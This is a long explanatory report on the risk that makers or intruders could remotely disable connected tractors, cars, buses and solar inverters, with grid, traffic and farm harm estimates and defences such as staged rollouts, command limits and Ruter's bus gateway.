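Much of the public research on tractors comes from an Australian hacker who calls himself Sick Codes. In August 2021 he claimed in *Being “root” on two Agriculture Companies (in Good Faith)* (Sick Codes, 2021) to have gained the highest level of access to John Deere's Operations Center worldwide and to a system run by Case, another tractor brand, in Brazil. He presented the work that month at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he started with basic flaws in Deere's websites, one of which revealed the user names of equipment owners. He then reached a remote system that, by his account, gave him control of some farm devices connected to the Operations Center.

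This claim is weaker evidence than the Kia and Subaru demonstrations. Curry unlocked a real car and described which commands worked on which models. Sick Codes is not known to have stopped or steered a tractor through the Operations Center, and it is unclear which devices he could have controlled or what he could have made them do.

A year later he returned to DEF CON and played the video game Doom on a Deere tractor display on which he had installed his own software. This break-in was different because it required physical access to the display's hardware. In The Record's *Q & A*, he said the first attempt had taken a while but he could now do it in about an hour.

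Deere replied that no customer's or dealer's equipment had been at risk, and that anyone with unlimited time and physical access can eventually interfere with a device. That is a fair answer to the demonstration itself, but taking one machine apart is also a good way to look for flaws in software that thousands of other machines run, and intruders might be able to exploit some of those flaws remotely.

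John Deere now pays outsiders to report security flaws. In November 2025 the company said that 84 hackers were taking part and had sent in more than 2,500 reports. Such programmes receive many duplicate and mistaken reports, so the figure is a better measure of how closely people are examining Deere's systems than of how many flaws those systems have.

### Accounts and passwords

Nobody in these cases is known to have stolen a maker's signing key. The intruders in the Polish case got into the controllers with default passwords, and Ramos-Lopez allegedly had a colleague's password. Starkloff, Curry and Bitdefender's researchers found flaws in websites or online services. Some of the devices accepted altered firmware without checking a signature. Viasat's modems may be a partial exception, because the intruders seem to have reached the update server, but it is unclear whether the modems checked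 signatures on what it sent.

This affects where makers should spend their effort, because guarding signing keys does not protect an installer's account. But an account is more limited than a signing key, since it gives an intruder only its owner's powers. With a dealer's powers, Curry's team could unlock a Kia but could not rewrite its brake software. A dealer's or installer's account may also cover only that company's customers. An intruder can do more damage by getting an administrator's account or by finding a flaw in the login itself, as Starkloff did.

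The pattern may also result as much from what researchers can test as from what attackers do. Anyone can examine a website from home, and a researcher can demonstrate a flaw there in an afternoon. Breaking into a maker's build server would be a serious crime, so independent researchers have little to publish about how well makers protect those servers. The SolarWinds intruders worked on that company's software for more than a year before anyone noticed. A similar intruder at an inverter or car company would not appear in this evidence until they used their access or somebody caught them.

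## How much harm could a mass shutdown do to power grids, roads and farms?

The wind turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022 kept turning, and so did the Polish turbines after intruders damaged their controllers in 2025. A mass shutdown of inverters would be more serious because the grid would lose the power they supply. Nobody has done this on a large scale, so estimates of the harm rely on calculations, computer models and blackouts that had other causes.

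### Why a sudden loss of power is dangerous

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers use from one second to the next. Engineers can see whether supply matches demand from the frequency of the current, which in Europe is 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency drops when supply falls short of demand and rises when there is too much.

Inertia slows this change. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants have heavy turbines and generators that spin in step with the grid. When a power station fails, the remaining machines give up some of their energy of motion and slow down a little. Ordinary solar inverters have no spinning parts and add no inertia, so a grid with a lot of solar power tends to have the least inertia around midday.

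Inertia gives the grid's reserves only a few seconds to respond. These reserves are power stations, batteries and other equipment that can quickly raise their output. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), according to *System Defence Plan* (2022), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. These fast reserves work within 0.2 Hz of the normal 50 Hz. Below 49.8 Hz, pumped-storage plants stop pumping and some customers who have agreed to interruptions lose their supply. Below 49 Hz, automatic switches start to cut off other customers (load shedding). ENTSO-E counts a fall to 47.5 Hz as a blackout.

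A sudden shutdown of solar inverters at noon would give Europe's grid operators no warning. The grid runs without solar power every night, but sunset takes hours and operators know when it is coming, so they can start other plants in advance.

### How fast the frequency would fall

Engineers use a simple formula for the first moments after a loss, before the reserves respond:

rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

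Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, and S is the total capacity of the system. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity, so H × S is the total stored energy.

Suppose a 300 GW, 50 Hz system with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 3 GW of generation. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 ÷ (2 × 4 × 300), or about 0.06 Hz per second. If the system loses 10 GW, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.21 Hz per second. If neither reserves nor customers responded, it would reach 49 Hz after about 16 seconds in the first case and 5 seconds in the second.

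These inputs are reasonable but slightly optimistic. In ENTSO-E's three scenarios for 2022, the load on the continental grid ranges from 200 to 435 GW. ENTSO-E's time constant for inertia seems to equal 2 × H, because the formula then matches its simulation of a 45 GW loss (1.6 Hz per second in a windy, sunny hour of 2030). If so, H was about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds in 2022 and could fall to about 1.6 seconds in such an hour of 2030. Losing 10 GW would then make the frequency fall by up to 0.36 Hz per second, still well below the 1 Hz per second that ENTSO-E considers the limit for current protection systems.

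ENTSO-E found that its defences kept the grid as a whole running after sudden losses of up to 5% of the load, which is 10 GW at the quietest times and about 20 GW at busy ones. In some cases, the grid survived because automatic switches cut off part of the demand.

The result depends on two conditions. The first is that not too many older generators disconnect when the frequency drops. ENTSO-E's survey found about 19 GW of generating capacity that would disconnect between 49.8 and 49 Hz, more than half of it at 49.5 Hz. Only some of this capacity would be running at any one time, but losing that part would worsen an already serious shortage.

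The other condition is that the grid stays connected. If overloaded lines disconnect and split it, as happened in November 2006, each part has less inertia and fewer reserves. ENTSO-E does not consider lower inertia critical for a 3 GW loss while the grid remains connected. But ENTSO-E (2025) has studied theoretical splits in which the frequency in both parts would change by more than 1 Hz per second, which could black out the entire system.

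### Small grids have less time

The same loss has a much larger effect on a small isolated grid. The *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026) from EirGrid and SONI, the grid operators for the island of Ireland, sets a minimum of 28,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in spinning machines. Using that figure for H × S, a 1 GW loss makes the frequency fall at about 0.9 Hz per second, just inside the operators' limit of 1 Hz per second. On the 300 GW system, the same loss would cause a fall of about 0.02 Hz per second.

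In Ireland, however, an attacker would need a larger share of the equipment. Forecast peak demand there for that week was about 5.7 GW, so 1 GW is about 18% of it, whereas 10 GW is about 3% of a 300 GW system.

*Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) examined a year of electricity market data from an unnamed Australian state. Rooftop solar at times met about 75% of the state's demand. The grid operator bought reserves mainly to cover ordinary accidents, such as the failure of a large generator, so the reserves did not rise with solar output. In the most vulnerable hours, they equalled only 10–15% of rooftop solar output. If a larger share of the panels had stopped at once, the reserves could not have replaced the lost power.

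Hui and colleagues found that such an attack would do serious damage to the whole grid only if the attacker planned it carefully around the grid's state at the time. But Australia's electricity market publishes much of the information an attacker would need. The researchers' model treats the grid as one large spinning machine, so it covers frequency but not local voltage.

Weather has already caused a mild version of a mass solar shutdown. On 16 March 2021, a fast-moving bank of cloud cut rooftop solar output in Western Australia by about 300 megawatts (MW) within a few minutes, and grid frequency dropped to 49.5 Hz. Load shedding there starts at 48.75 Hz, so the grid still had some margin.

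### How much power could one maker remove?

News reports and politicians usually give the installed capacity of a maker's inverters. The power at risk at any moment is much smaller:

power at risk = installed capacity × share connected × current output

The share connected is the fraction of the fleet that someone could command remotely, and the current output is what the panels are producing as a fraction of their maximum.

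The most widely used capacity figure is for Huawei. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (Groothuis, 2025), a question from a member of the European Parliament to the European Commission, put Huawei's share of the European market at over 115 GW. It cited the SolarPower Europe study, in which the engineering company DNV counted 114 GW of Huawei inverters shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023. Shipments only approximate the capacity in use, because some inverters may have failed or sat in warehouses, and the count leaves out everything shipped since 2023.

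DNV had no data on what share of inverters are connected, so it assumed that each maker could reach 70% of its own. It is reasonable to assume that output is 60% of capacity at midday on a sunny spring day and 10% at midday on a dull winter day. Huawei's power at risk would then be about 48 GW in spring, 8 GW in winter and almost nothing at night, apart from inverters that also control batteries. If Huawei could reach only 30% of its inverters, the spring figure would fall to about 21 GW.

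Even the lower spring figure is seven times the 3 GW that Europe's fast reserves cover. The higher figure is about 16% of a 300 GW load, and ENTSO-E's simulations only went up to 10%. If somebody could switch off all of Huawei's connected inverters at noon on a sunny day, nothing published gives much confidence that the continental grid would survive.

The effect could be smaller if inverters check in with a cloud every few minutes, because they would not all receive a stop command in the same second, and reserves cope better with a loss spread over several minutes. Malicious firmware set to act at a fixed time would still stop them all together. There is no evidence that Huawei has prepared any such shutdown. The same calculation applies to an intruder who breaks into any large manufacturer's cloud.

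### How much would it take?

In the most detailed European study, which SolarPower Europe published in April 2025, DNV used ENTSO-E's grid models to test the loss or manipulation of several gigawatts of solar power. According to the summary, a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have "significant implications" for the grid. DNV also estimated that seven manufacturers could each remotely control more than 10 GW, although multiplying its published shipment figures by 70% gives only six.

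The main text is more reassuring about frequency than the summary is. It describes the European grid as quite resilient to sudden losses, citing a 2023 event in which two French nuclear plants tripped at the same moment. The grid lost 2.66 GW, but the frequency dropped only to about 49.88 Hz. DNV was more worried about voltage. SolarPower Europe withheld the detailed scenarios and results because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot check what the 3 GW figure means.

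Forescout, citing earlier research, said that losing 4.5 GW would be enough to bring the European grid's frequency down to 49 Hz and start load shedding. It calculated that this was less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity, a figure that assumes every panel is producing at full power. At 60% output, an attacker would need nearly 3% of the capacity, and at 10% output about 17%.

The 4.5 GW figure also looks too low. Hui and colleagues criticised an earlier study that used the same number for leaving out inertia and treating reserves as fixed. Demand also falls with frequency, because many motors slow down and use less power. ENTSO-E assumes a drop of 2% per hertz, which is 6 GW per hertz on a 300 GW system. After a loss of 4.5 GW, the reserves would supply 3 GW and a fall of 0.25 Hz would cut demand by the other 1.5 GW, so the frequency would settle at about 49.75 Hz. It would take a loss of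 about 9 GW for it to settle at 49 Hz. This calculation is rough, because the frequency could dip lower before it settled and older generators might disconnect on the way down.

Other estimates are close to 9 GW. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, said in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that controlling roughly 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption. The council's members compete with Chinese manufacturers, but his figure is plausible. DW has also reported other experts' estimates of 6 to 10 GW.

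### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, without a cyberattack, after a far smaller initial loss. The final report of a 49-member expert panel (ENTSO-E, 2026) traced the blackout to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected one after another.

Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. Power stations and many inverters can raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow that delivers no energy to customers. If too little equipment absorbs reactive power, the voltage rises and generators disconnect to avoid damage.

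The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describe a grid with several weaknesses that day. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so it did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators damped the earlier oscillations, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. They had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and just before the collapse only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

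At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and one second after that, another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. One inverter company reported that small systems, such as household solar panels, also disconnected.

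Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers, started but could not stop the collapse. It helps when there is too little power, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. *How China could crash Europe's energy grid*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports that the collapse cost Spain an estimated €4 billion.

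Spain's grid collapsed after a drop of 2.2 GW, but France lost more than that in 2023 without a blackout. Spain's loss was so damaging because of where and when it happened, and the only disturbance elsewhere in Europe's grid was in a small area of southern France. It is therefore misleading to argue from Spain's collapse, as Groothuis did, that Chinese vendors with 219 GW could shut down Europe's grid. The 219 GW is also installed capacity, whereas the 2.2 GW was power actually being produced.

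ECFR goes further and warns that losing only a few hundred megawatts could cause blackouts across Europe. The first of the three big Spanish disconnections was that small. But generators of this size fail regularly, and the grid almost always copes. An attacker who could remove only that much would have to hit a weak part of the grid when it was already under strain.

### Attacks on voltage

DNV's main concern was that someone could make many inverters switch suddenly between supplying and absorbing reactive power, rather than just turn them off. The voltage would swing, and protective devices might then disconnect larger generators nearby. DNV was unsure how far and how quickly existing controls would counteract this, and said that nobody could test it physically at scale.

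*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the possible effect by modelling Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Enphase changed its inverters' settings in 2015. The researchers searched internet scanning data for solar equipment that strangers could reach directly. They found 66,379 devices in more than 150 countries, at least 11,826 of them with known security flaws. On Oahu they found 571 exposed and vulnerable devices, which together controlled 41.1 MW.

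They added these devices to a model of the island's grid and had a computer search for the most damaging settings. The worst combination pushed the voltage more than 10% below normal at 18 of the grid's 37 connection points and overloaded 6 of its 89 lines. Such conditions can damage motors and transformers or cause local outages.

Raymaker and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. It assumes that the attacker controls all of the devices, knows the grid well and chooses the best setting for each device. The model is also synthetic, so it resembles Oahu's grid without copying it exactly. The result suggests that an attack on voltage needs much less power than one on frequency, but it does not show that 41 MW would black out the island.

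Experts quoted in DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) think that Chinese inverters are unlikely to cause a Europe-wide blackout but could disrupt supply in particular regions. This fits the evidence from Spain and Oahu, since voltage trouble is usually regional. People who warn of a continental blackout mostly disagree with these experts about how much capacity an attacker could reach. If an attacker could switch off 40 GW within seconds, the whole continent would be at risk of a blackout. A flaw in one installer's account or one regional server would let an attacker switch off far less, but control of a large maker's entire cloud might be enough.

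### Roads

Stopped cars block the traffic behind them, so a mass shutdown could also hold up people whose cars still work. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many stopped cars it would take to bring Manhattan's traffic to a halt.

The researchers first simulated traffic on a three-lane road, with rules for how drivers follow the car in front and change lanes. Then they stopped randomly chosen cars where they were. The simulations ranged from almost empty roads to packed ones, and from no stopped cars to all of them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations.

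This happened because the stopped cars formed a line across the road. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes leave no room to pass if their centres are less than about 14 metres apart. On a kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 possible pairs with one car from each lane. Each pair has a chance of just under 3% of blocking the road, so the chance that at least one does is about 60%. The formula also worked well on recorded positions of real cars.

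The physicists then calculated the chance of a blockage for each street in Manhattan and mapped which parts of the island drivers could still reach. Below about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, nearly every hospital and fire station remained accessible. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces, and above 20 almost every street was blocked. Thirteen stopped cars per kilometre of lane is about 30% of all vehicles in moderate traffic, or about 10% of the number that would fill the streets bumper to bumper.

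Smaller attacks could still cause serious local trouble. In simulations with 2,500 stopped cars across Manhattan, more than 95% of the road network usually stayed open, but in one run the cars blocked over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park. In a separate simulation, jams built up over time even below the threshold.

Each of the four largest makers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that the chance of citywide disruption would be over 40% if one of these makers were compromised during rush hour, and over 95% if two were. This assumes that an attacker could stop every car of an affected make, including those too old to have a modem. If only half of a maker's cars were connected, the attacker could stop only about 5% of the traffic. With that share stopped, the researchers estimated the chance of citywide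 disruption at below 10%, based on a hypothetical case in which 20 separate networks each served 5% of the connected cars and an intruder got into just one.

The larger uncertainty is whether an attacker could stop moving cars at all. Most of the remote locks described so far prevent a car from starting, so it would stay parked and not block traffic. Millions of people might be unable to get to work, but ambulances could still use the roads. The faulty Jeep update in 2025 shows that bad software can cut a car's power on the motorway, though those cars failed at different times and places. In the simulation, all the cars stop at once, and nobody pushes them aside or tows them away.

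No real event has tested the model. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at once, far below the threshold.

### Farms

A locked tractor does not harm other people's machines, and in January it may do little harm to its owner. During planting or harvest, however, it can cost the owner part of a year's income, because each has to be done within a few weeks.

Agronomists at Purdue University in Indiana estimate that each day of delay in planting corn reduces the potential yield by about 0.3% in early May and about 1% by the end of the month. Suppose a lock stops a farmer from planting 1,000 acres for a week in late May. With a normal yield of 200 bushels per acre and a price of $4 per bushel, the farmer would lose about 14,000 bushels, worth $56,000. A week-long lock in winter might require only a phone call and a technician's visit.

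Harvest losses from a shutdown would depend on the crop and the weather. In trials at Ohio State University, nearly 90% of the corn yield lost to late harvesting came from delays beyond mid-November. A farmer whose combine stopped for a week in early October might therefore lose very little corn. Delay is riskier for ripe wheat, because rain can make the grain sprout in the ear, making it suitable for animal feed rather than bread flour.

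The effect on a country's food supply would be smaller than the effect on individual farms. If a lock delayed a fifth of a country's corn planting by a week in late May, the national crop would shrink by about 1.4%, well within the usual yearly variation from weather. Planting also moves north with the spring, so an attack in any one week would miss many regions. Grain stores would spread the shortage over months.

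Older machines would reduce the harm further. A tractor without a modem cannot receive a remote command, and many farmers keep an old one for lighter work or as a spare. It may be slower and less precise, but it could keep planting going. Neighbours and contractors could also help. Combines are harder to replace because they are expensive, many farms have only one, and everyone nearby needs theirs in the same weeks. Contractors who harvest for many farms probably have newer machines than most of their customers, so a remote lock could disable some of the backup machines too.

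In May 2024, a strong solar storm disrupted the satellite positioning that guides many tractors, in the middle of planting in the American Midwest. This shared failure was milder than a mass shutdown because the tractors still ran, but some farmers stopped and waited. Those who could steer accurately enough by hand carried on.

### Speed, reach and recovery

The table's recovery time for power comes from the Iberian blackout. Most of the other entries are estimates based on the models and earlier failures.

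| | Power grids | Roads | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time until serious harm** | Seconds to minutes | Minutes if moving cars stop; hours if cars only fail to start | Days, and only in season |
| **Likely reach** | A region or a small isolated grid; a continent only in an extreme case | Cities with many affected cars | Farms that depend on connected machines and are planting or harvesting |
| **Recovery** | Half a day or more for power; weeks or months for bricked inverters | Hours or days to clear the roads; longer to repair bricked cars | Days to unlock or borrow a machine; a year to replace a lost crop |

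Power grids are the most urgent concern because people cannot intervene before the damage spreads. In the Spanish cascade, the grid lost its links with France and Morocco less than half a minute after the first big disconnection. A farmer has days to find another tractor, and police can start towing cars within the hour. A blackout would also affect roads and farms, since traffic lights, fuel pumps and grain dryers need electricity.

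Operators can restore power by restarting the grid with conventional plants and leaving solar inverters disconnected, although they would have less power on sunny days until the inverters returned. They would have to be sure that the inverters stayed off, because an intruder who still controlled them could make thousands reconnect or change their output while the grid was weak.

How long the machines stay out of use depends on whether they are locked or bricked. A maker can release a simple lock with one command, as long as its servers and the mobile network still work. Bricked machines may need a technician or a new part, and no maker has enough technicians to visit a million homes quickly. Enercon needed almost eight weeks to reconnect most of its wind turbines after the satellite attack in 2022. If intruders have used the maker's update system, the maker also has to secure that system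 before using it to send the repair.

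## What can owners and makers do to limit remote control?

Makers can guard against a mass shutdown by making harmful updates and commands harder to send and by limiting how many machines each one reaches. Owners have fewer options, but some, including Oslo's transport company Ruter, have begun to put their own controls between the maker and the machine.

### Splitting approval between people

If one employee can release software alone, one mistake or one stolen password is enough to send a bad update. A maker can require several people to sign each release, as Uptane recommends for its most important keys, or it can split a single key into pieces.

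In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people. The maker picks a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's numerical value and gives each of four employees a different point on it. Any three of them can work out the curve and recover the key, but two cannot, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. But the whole key then exists briefly on one computer, where malware could copy it. Separate signatures avoid this because each person's key stays on their own device.

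Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given signing key in a year. A maker with one key then has a 1% chance of losing control of its signatures. If it requires signatures from three of four keys and the thefts are independent, the chance falls to about four in a million. The real benefit is much smaller, because the four employees who hold the keys probably log in through the same company system, and an intruder who controls that system may get all the keys at once.

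Extra signatures also fail if everyone signs the same bad file. The SolarWinds intruders added their code before the signing, so three honest signers would probably have approved it too. To catch this, a maker can have two separately run servers build the software from the same source code and compare the results. If an intruder has tampered with one server, the files will differ. Programmers have to do extra work to make the builds match exactly, and the comparison won't reveal malicious code already in the source.

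Splitting approval also takes time. When a release needs signatures from three of four people, having two of them on holiday can hold up an urgent security fix.

### Limiting how many machines a command can reach

An installer should be able to switch off one customer's inverter without several approvals, but the maker's cloud can put tighter restrictions on a command to 10,000 inverters. If an account can command at most 1,000 machines an hour, an intruder would need about six weeks to reach a million, and somebody would probably notice long before then. A separate system that the account cannot change has to enforce the limit, or the intruder will raise it.

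Inverters could also protect the grid by waiting a random time before acting on a stop command. If 10 gigawatts of solar power stopped over an hour instead of all at once, the grid would lose about 170 megawatts a minute, which would give operators time to start other plants. But operators sometimes need solar systems to stop quickly in an emergency, so the delay would need an exception, which an attacker would try to use. Malicious firmware could also remove the delay.

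### Staged rollouts

A hypothetical carmaker with a million connected vehicles sends an update to 1% of them on day 1 and, if nothing goes wrong, to larger groups on days 4, 8 and 15. The table compares a fault that blacks out the screen as soon as the car restarts with one that has no effect until day 31.

| Day | Cars scheduled to have the update | Cars failed: immediate fault | Cars failed: fault set for day 31 |
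|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 10,000 (rollout stopped) | 0 |
| 8 | 400,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 15 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 31 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the fault appears immediately, the maker stops the rollout after the first 10,000 cars, and the other 990,000 never receive the update. A timed fault lets those first cars work normally for a month, so the maker has no reason to stop, and every car has the update by the time any of them fails.

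An accidental fault might leave the maker time to fix some cars before they fail. Suppose an update creates a file that slowly fills each car's memory, and the car fails 30 days after installation. The first 10,000 cars would fail on day 31, the next 90,000 on day 34, and the last 600,000 on day 45. The maker would have two weeks to fix the last group, though it would have little time to release the fix in stages. Someone planting a fault on purpose would choose a fixed date, so that all the cars failed together and the maker had no early failures to warn it.

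The maker could limit the update to 1% of the fleet for five weeks, which would catch a fault set for day 31 but not one set for day 90. Meanwhile, the other 99% would go without its fixes. Testers can also set a car's clock forward, which should expose a simple date trigger but not code that waits for an outside signal. Reviewing the code before release is a better defence against deliberate faults than watching the first cars to receive the update.

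Releasing an update in stages can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one car in 1,000, about ten of the first 10,000 cars will have it, and the maker is almost certain to see at least one. If it affects one in 100,000, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that first group. Such a fault would affect about ten cars in a fleet of one million, so missing it is usually less serious, unless it affects the brakes.

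The maker also has to detect failed updates. A bricked car cannot send an error report, so the maker should treat a car that stops sending data after an update as a possible failure. As with limits on commands, an intruder who can change the update schedule can send the update to everyone on the first day.

### Limits inside the machine

Makers can also build in limits that no remote message can change. A car could reject any stop command while it is moving, and an inverter could reject extreme frequency settings. These limits would need to be in hardware, or in memory that a technician can change only at the machine, because an update could remove them from ordinary firmware. They would then still work if an intruder controlled the maker's entire cloud.

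Disconnecting a part from the modem also prevents the maker from repairing it remotely. If the brake controller is disconnected, for example, owners have to visit a workshop for new brake software, and many recalled cars go unrepaired for a long time.

A machine that keeps a copy of its previous software can return to it when a new version fails to start. This might have spared Rivian owners several days with dark screens in 2023. It would have helped Jeep owners less in 2025, because their cars started normally and failed later. Malicious software could also erase the old copy first.

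Going back to an earlier software version can also be dangerous, because that version may contain a flaw that attackers know about. A reasonable compromise is to let the machine return automatically to the last version that worked, but require someone to be physically at the machine to install anything older.

### Refusing updates and going offline

Owners who put off the Jeep update avoided its fault, but refusing updates can be difficult. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* notes that many carmakers insist on updates and that some threaten to void the warranties of owners who refuse. In Germany, Deye's customers blocked its update servers on their home routers, but the updates apparently arrived from other addresses.

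Disconnecting the machine completely works better, because no one can remotely send a command to an inverter that has no data logger or a tractor that has no modem. Technicians can still install updates by cable, as they do for Singapore's Yutong buses. Pelican, which sells Yutong buses in Britain, says it also updates them by cable, and only with the customer's written permission. Jalopnik notes that this seems to contradict Ruter's findings, although British buses may have a different set-up.

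Updating by cable also slows an attack. A team that updates ten buses a day would need 70 days to update Britain's roughly 700 Yutong buses. A fault that showed quickly would therefore reach only a few dozen before somebody noticed, though one timed to appear three months later would still reach them all.

Taking a machine offline does not stop code already installed in it from disabling it. The Polish trains stopped at rival workshops without receiving any signal. Some machines also need a connection to keep working, as Porsche owners in Russia apparently discovered when their anti-theft units lost contact. An owner who plans to run a machine offline should test it that way for several weeks before relying on it.

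### Ruter's controls

Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that suppliers could take control of connected buses and that others could break into the supply chain, according to GPS Daily. Controls on the bus can protect against both risks because they work regardless of who sent the message. They are practical on the Yutong bus because it has only one connection to protect.

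The simplest control is to take out the SIM card. Bus-News reports that this disconnects the bus immediately, so Ruter can do it in an emergency. Jalopnik, citing the car site Carscoops, says Ruter decided not to remove the cards permanently because other necessary systems could suffer, but does not name those systems. Ruter mentions only software updates and diagnostics as uses of the maker's connection, so those are the only services a bus would clearly lose.

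The cameras could be another. Ruter said in 2025 that they had no internet connection. But Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026), updated in June, says the cameras send pictures over the internet to the operators only, through equipment added later. It does not say whether that equipment uses the same SIM card.

Owners could instead use a local gateway, a device under their control that every message has to pass through. It could send battery readings to the maker, hold updates until the owner approves them, and block stop commands. A Lithuanian law bars Chinese makers from remotely controlling larger solar and wind parks, which pushes owners there towards similar devices.

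By June 2026, Ruter had introduced a way to monitor incoming signals and delay them before they reach the bus. It was still developing its firewall and planned to test more vehicles that year.

Ruter will probably gain more from delaying updates than from inspecting them. If an update is encrypted, Ruter can see that it has arrived but cannot read it without Yutong's help. Even if Ruter can read the file, finding hidden code is slow, as it was on the Polish trains. A delay lets Ruter install the update on one bus first, or wait to see whether it causes trouble in other cities, though waiting only works if some of those cities install it sooner.

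Attackers can also get in through the gateway itself, as they did through the firewalls at the Polish wind and solar farms. A bus company that installs a gateway has to keep the software updated and the passwords strong, and a small company may do this worse than the maker would.

Norway's transport ministry wrote in an August 2026 consultation paper that a lack of knowledge made it hard to judge whether technical changes to buses were possible or worthwhile (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*). It has asked the national road authority to build up expertise, in contact with Ruter and others.

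The ministry also warns against relying on one supplier, since a digital attack on that company could stop a large part of the country's bus fleet. Buying from several makers limits the damage without any changes to the buses. If four makers each supplied a quarter of the fleet, an attack on one of them could stop only a quarter of the buses. But the bus companies would need more kinds of spare parts and would have to monitor four update systems.

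### Security fixes use the same channel

All of these owner controls also delay security fixes, because the channel that can disable a machine is usually the fastest way to repair a flaw that would let someone else disable it.

Refusing updates is riskier when attackers can still reach the machine remotely. An offline inverter with several known flaws can still be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to come to the house. Owners are worst off if they refuse updates but stay online. The Deye customers who blocked the update servers did this if their inverters could still reach the internet in other ways.

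Ruter's delays create the same problem for a short time. If it holds a security fix for two weeks, attackers can study the fix and use the flaw during that time, although the gateway may block them. Holding urgent updates for less time than ordinary ones would make sense, but the maker decides which are urgent, and an intruder would presumably label a malicious update urgent too. A warning about the flaw from an independent body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, would help an owner decide which updates to let through quickly.

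Most households are probably still better off accepting updates automatically, because they cannot inspect software and the failure of a single car or inverter does limited damage. Bus companies and operators of large solar parks have more to lose from a mass failure, and they can test an update on one machine before installing it on the rest.

### The John Deere repair dispute

Tractor owners have fought for a different kind of control, the ability to repair and reprogram their machines without a dealer. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two states sued Deere for providing its full repair software only to authorised dealers, and three more states joined later. The FTC argued that this gave Deere an illegal monopoly on repairs, which raised costs and left farmers waiting for technicians.

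Deere called the suit baseless. PBS Wisconsin reports that the company said it could not monopolise repair services because its dealers, rather than Deere itself, provide them. That argument may have helped in court, but farmers still depend on Deere when their tractors need software that only it makes.

The two sides settled on July 8, 2026, so no court decided who was right. Deere did not admit the allegations. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, endorsed the settlement, though he had dissented from the decision to sue.

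The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, for ten years requires Deere to offer American owners and independent repairers the same repair tools as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". The tools must let them reprogram controllers, update software wirelessly on suitable machines, and reset electronic locks and immobilisers when a repair requires it. Deere has until December 31, 2026 to let them reprogram and diagnose machines offline. Some functions for engines from an unnamed outside manufacturer depend on that company's approval.

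The settlement gains the force of law only when the judge signs it, according to the FTC's announcement. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere agreed to follow the terms until the judge decides, so farmers should not have to wait for the signature.

Farmers had also sued Deere, which agreed in April 2026 to settle for $99 million. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the settlement is expected to cover more than 200,000 customers, an average of less than $500 each before any legal fees. Both sides agreed that it covers the same repair tools as the FTC's settlement. One former lead plaintiff, the Missouri farmer Jared Wilson, objected that the compensation was inadequate. The judge set a deadline of December 4, 2026 for objections and a hearing on January 19, 2027 to consider whether the deal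 is fair.

Neither settlement covers Deere's construction machinery. According to Farm Policy News, a Chicago landscaping contractor has sued the company over repairs to those machines, making many of the same accusations.

### Does owner access make tractors safer?

Supporters of repair rights see owner access as protection against the maker. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that people who cannot legally fix their own machines are "at the mercy of a corporation". A farmer with offline tools might get a tractor running again if Deere went bankrupt, lost its servers in an attack or locked the machine by mistake. If only dealers could help, a shutdown during harvest would leave thousands of farmers waiting for the same few technicians.

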